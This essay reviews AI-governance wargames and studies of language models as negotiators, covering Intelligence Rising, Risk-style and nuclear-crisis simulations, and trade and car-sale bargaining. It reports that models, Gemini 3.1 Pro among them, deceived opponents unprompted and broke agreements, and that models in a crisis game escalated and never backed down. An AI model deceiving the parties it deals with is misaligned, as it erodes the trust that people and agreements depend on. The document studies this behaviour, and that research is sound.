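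Outcomes in the games tended to be better when governments coordinated or when players paused development before the most advanced level, though the facilitators thought such pauses were perhaps less realistic. They also came to believe that a good ending often depended on a treaty that let each side keep its own system of government. Without such a treaty, the side that was behind could see the leading side's success as a threat to its existence. Threats and displays of resolve make this problem worse, because the side that is behind needs reassurance.

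Players in the game mostly treat compute as something to seize or block. In about a third of the more recent games, it was the main reason for China's moves against Taiwan, and Chinese forces took over the island's chip factories. The recurring patterns the facilitators describe do not include staged chip licences or governments testing each other's models. Players could have proposed audits of AI companies but rarely made them a priority.

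### What three facilitators' memories can support

The published findings come from a structured elicitation of expert opinion from three senior facilitators, who had also helped design the game and who wrote the paper with Alexander Saeri. Each facilitator separately listed answers to three questions, including which storylines and strategies kept recurring. The three then grouped their answers in a session led by Saeri. Only 17 of the 43 games had written reports that they could use to refresh their memories.

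Nobody counted how often each event occurred, so words such as "usually" are based on impressions. The most relevant finding must also rest on a small sample, because few games produced an agreement to slow down. If there had been five such games and someone cheated in four, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate of cheating would run from about 38 to 96 per cent.

Part of the racing was built into the game. Its designers had companies pull ahead unless governments acted early, and they made technology advance faster than they expected in reality so that participants would take rapid progress seriously. The defection check also prompts every party to consider cheating, so cheating under that rule was not spontaneous. The rules, like Gan's model, include the assumption that verification discourages cheating, so the game cannot confirm it. The broken promises outside the defection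 check are better evidence, because the rules allowed secrecy without suggesting that anyone use it to deceive.

The approaching end of the game may also explain some of the cheating. A game lasts between four and five hours on average, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that late agreements often collapsed in the closing minutes. As the repeated-game condition implies, players who know the game is about to end have little future cooperation to lose. Governments do not normally face a last round, but the designers could answer that radically transformative AI would create one, since a country that had it might no longer need anyone's cooperation. If so, the collapse is realistic, but the players' behaviour can't show whether such AI would have that effect.

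The players were mostly young, educated and from Europe or North America, and many worked in AI or were training to do so. They portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the US government, which is evidence of how Western AI specialists imagine the Chinese government. The facilitators noticed that players were less comfortable in Chinese roles. Even American players found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

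The study identifies several ways an agreement could fail, including an attack by the side that is behind. Negotiators can check a draft treaty against each of these failures, but they can't use the study to estimate how likely any of them is.

### Models that promise and betray

In experiments with language models, researchers can count behaviour that wargame facilitators could only recall from memory. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 1,136 games of a simplified version of the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret objective of controlling two particular regions. Players see only the territories they hold or border. Once a turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages with one opponent, but the rules don't enforce promises. Players can also place troops on an opponent's territory to help that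 opponent.

In 82 of the games, one person from a group of 40 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, played against three models. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with models only. They used six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, some of them much weaker than others.

| Measure | People | Mix of six models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
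| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops given, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations in which the player deceived | Not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |

People drove harder bargains than the models. They very rarely promised troops, and they walked away more often, closing a deal in 73.5 per cent of negotiations, compared with 94 per cent for the mix of models, according to the researchers' tables. It is less certain that people and the mix of models differed in how often they accepted deals without a counteroffer, since the result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057), but people clearly differed from Gemini 3.1 Pro. O'Neill and colleagues' summary also describes people as significantly less reliable partners than models. Their test supports this only for Gemini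 3.1 Pro, because the gap between people (65.4 per cent) and the mix of models (70.2 per cent) could easily be chance.

Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived its opponents more often than the average model but also kept more of its agreements. A player can mislead a partner about its aims while doing what it promised that turn, so keeping promises is weaker evidence of good intentions than it looks. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each AI player had deceived by reading the private reasons it gave for its messages. The human players gave no such reasons, so it is not known how often they lied.

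The models deceived without being instructed to, although they had been told that only one player could win and that deals were not binding. They were, however, instructed to probe their opponents. The standard instructions told every model to use conversations "to gain insight into other's strategies", and the command for starting a conversation was called "collude".

Small changes to the instructions had large effects. Models told to propose deals in their own favour won 30.9 per cent of games, up from 22.2 per cent, and models told to deceive when necessary won 32.7 per cent. A model told to choose one partner and return to it every turn kept 77.0 per cent of its agreements, up from 70.6 per cent, and deceived in 7.4 per cent of negotiations, down from 21.1 per cent. This fits the theory that repeated dealings support honesty, but the instruction also told the model to stay with its partner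 regardless of circumstances, which alone may explain the change.

Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, examined more directly whether stated intentions match later moves. In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in 2026, he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a crisis. The models announced their intentions and chose their actions separately, which made a mismatch possible, but Payne reports that they attempted deception spontaneously. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and no model ever chose to accommodate its rival or withdraw. Real governments have done both, as the Soviet Union did over Cuba in 1962, which is a reason to doubt the models as substitutes for leaders.

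### Signing a deal and getting something from it

Bargaining over chips is closer to trade than to conquest. In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), six invented countries negotiate tariffs and shares of each other's markets once a year for five years. The simulation then calculates what each exporter can deliver and gives every country an economic score out of 100, based on growth, jobs, prices, trade balance and supplies. The researchers ran about 500 five-year episodes, using GPT-4o-mini for every agent that used a language model.

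A signed deal can leave the buyer worse off. In an example with invented numbers, a country buys 50 units of machinery from one supplier, 30 from a second and 20 from a third. It signs a deal to raise the first supplier's share to 60 per cent. Under the rules, the other two shrink in proportion, to 24 and 16. If the first supplier can fill only two-thirds of its total orders and spreads the shortfall proportionally among its customers, it delivers 40 units instead of 60, and the country gets 80 units instead of 100.

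Agents that reasoned step by step reached agreement in 75 per cent of negotiations but scored only 57.1. An agent called TACTIC, which keeps notes on its partners' reliability and revises them after each delivery, reached agreement in 85 per cent and scored 68.8. Over 20 consecutive episodes its score rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version that kept no memory between episodes reached 65.2. Counting agreements is a poor way to judge negotiators. The H200 licences also showed this, because Washington approved hundreds of thousands of chips but Beijing kept most of them out.

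Kong and colleagues instructed TACTIC to infer a partner's limits and to plan a main demand, a concession and a fallback. Its opponents in the 20-episode test also did not learn from one episode to the next, which made them easier to understand than a ministry that adapts. The experiment reveals little about whether a party would keep its word, because signed terms take effect automatically and deliveries fall short through limited capacity rather than bad faith.

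One version somewhat resembles chip controls, as it closes a route for high-technology exports and adds a prohibitive tariff at the start. TACTIC's score fell by 16.7 per cent in this version, and the step-by-step agents' score fell by 32.2 per cent. But the researchers imposed the controls, so no country chose them, threatened them or offered to lift them in return for something else.

Most commitment tests are worth making only if the side that learns something can use it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) studied how negotiators use such information by having copies of the model Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The deal had ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty, and each side valued them differently. In some negotiations, the researchers gave one or both sides a ranked list of what the other wanted. They ran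 100 negotiations for each arrangement.

A seller who learns that the buyer badly wants quick delivery should offer it in exchange for a higher price. In the simulated negotiations, models acting as informed sellers identified the buyer's priorities correctly, but often gave way on them and got little in return. When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither side knew. The final deal depended more on the first price mentioned than on what the two sides valued. Requiring the models to state a concession and a matching demand before each offer did not make the final agreements more efficient.

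The models' training as helpful assistants may explain why they accommodated so readily, though the experiment did not isolate that cause. It also did not test signalling, because the researchers gave the informed side its knowledge instead of leaving it to infer this from offers and refusals. Cosentino and colleagues show that, at least in these models, understanding a rival and gaining from that understanding are separate abilities. A simulated ministry might therefore understand its opponent's position perfectly and still make concessions that no real ministry would.

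### Why a good negotiator can be a poor stand-in

An analyst who uses a model to predict a ministry's behaviour needs it to reproduce the ministry's mistakes. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) distinguishes between solvers, which are models used to find the best move, and samplers, which are models used to reproduce the range of things people might do. A sampler should hesitate, concede late, misjudge its strength and accept imperfect deals about as often as real negotiators do. Making a model better at solving problems does not necessarily make it a better sampler.

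Andric tested models as samplers by simulating negotiations over a new regulation. A public authority and four interested parties had 15 turns to agree, and the authority decided anything left unresolved. Two of the three scenarios concerned limits on trading by banks. The third concerned who should lose electricity first in an emergency, with data-centre operators among the parties. On each turn, a party could support, oppose, concede, make a counter-proposal or leave.

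With no notes on the negotiation, the models failed to agree in 314 of 315 runs. None of the 135 runs with reasoning modes switched on, which let the models think privately before answering, produced an agreement. But reasoning made some of the negotiations look far more lifelike. In the electricity scenario, DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning softened its positions in 93 per cent of runs and never followed the same path twice, yet all 15 runs ended without agreement. An analyst who read a few transcripts would probably have found them convincing.

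Agreement was possible in this task. Simple programs following textbook concession strategies agreed in most runs, and so did the models once they kept a short record of concessions and open issues. With that record, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2 agreed in 84 of 90 runs. Andric does not consider the record a solution, because near-universal agreement is also unrealistic. American agencies that negotiate rules with the affected parties reach full consensus about a third of the time.

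The near-total failure to agree may have been partly rational, since a party lost nothing directly by letting the authority decide. The textbook programs faced the same rule and still agreed, which weakens this explanation but does not eliminate it. The comparison with people is also loose, because no human group played these scenarios. Even so, the result is strong enough to rule out the common practice of running a model a few dozen times, finding the transcripts plausible and reporting the share that ended in a deal as a forecast.

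Simulations of this kind also leave out divisions within governments, which mattered in the real negotiations. In TradeWar, a single agent plays each country, so ministries cannot disagree as the US Treasury and Commerce Department apparently did over the November 2026 data-centre rule, and every move looks like deliberate policy. Intelligence Rising is a little better, because two or three people usually share a team and American elections interrupt their plans.

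None of these experiments had the parties bargain over chip licences, access to unreleased models or joint safety tests. Applying their results to such bargaining assumes that parties would behave as they did when the subject was land, cars, tariffs or nuclear threats, and nobody has yet tested that assumption.

### What simulations are useful for

Simulations are best at finding flaws in a draft agreement. A government could give a draft incident-reporting procedure to a team of officials or to several models and ask them to hide an incident without breaking the rules. If someone who knows the law and the technology confirms that a way of hiding it would work outside the game, that is enough to justify changing the wording, even if the player who found it doesn't behave like a real ministry.

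Researchers could also use these games to compare rules, for example by having the same players negotiate over chip licences that expire after two months in half the games and after a year in the other half. Unrealistic players may distort both halves in similar ways, so the difference between them is more trustworthy than either result alone. But researchers would need nearly 400 games under each rule to distinguish reliably between a deal that breaks down half the time and one that breaks down 60 per cent of the time. Intelligence Rising's facilitators ran 43 games in almost four years, whereas models can play that many in an afternoon. The models would first have to pass a check like Andric's, because if they never agree under any rule, their games can't show which rule is better.

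A harder check would use real events. Researchers could give a model everything known on 16 November 2026, when Washington issued its data-centre rule, and see how often it has Beijing extend the minerals suspension, let it lapse or retaliate in some other way. They would have to use a model trained before that date, because a later one's training data might include the outcome. One event can't validate a simulation, but a model that repeatedly gave almost no chance to what actually happened would be a poor guide to future cases.

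Officials may benefit more from playing a wargame than from its results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed their game mainly to teach, and report that participants came away with more appreciation of how other parties' aims can defeat a sensible plan. The officials who would staff the US-China incident channel could rehearse a call about a runaway AI agent and find out whether they know whom to contact and which logs they are allowed to share.

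The experiments with models apply most directly where a model does the negotiating. If a company lets an AI agent arrange the terms of a data-centre lease or a testing contract, the other side can exploit the agent's readiness to accept a first offer. The company can measure this weakness beforehand by having the agent bargain against deliberately tough opponents.
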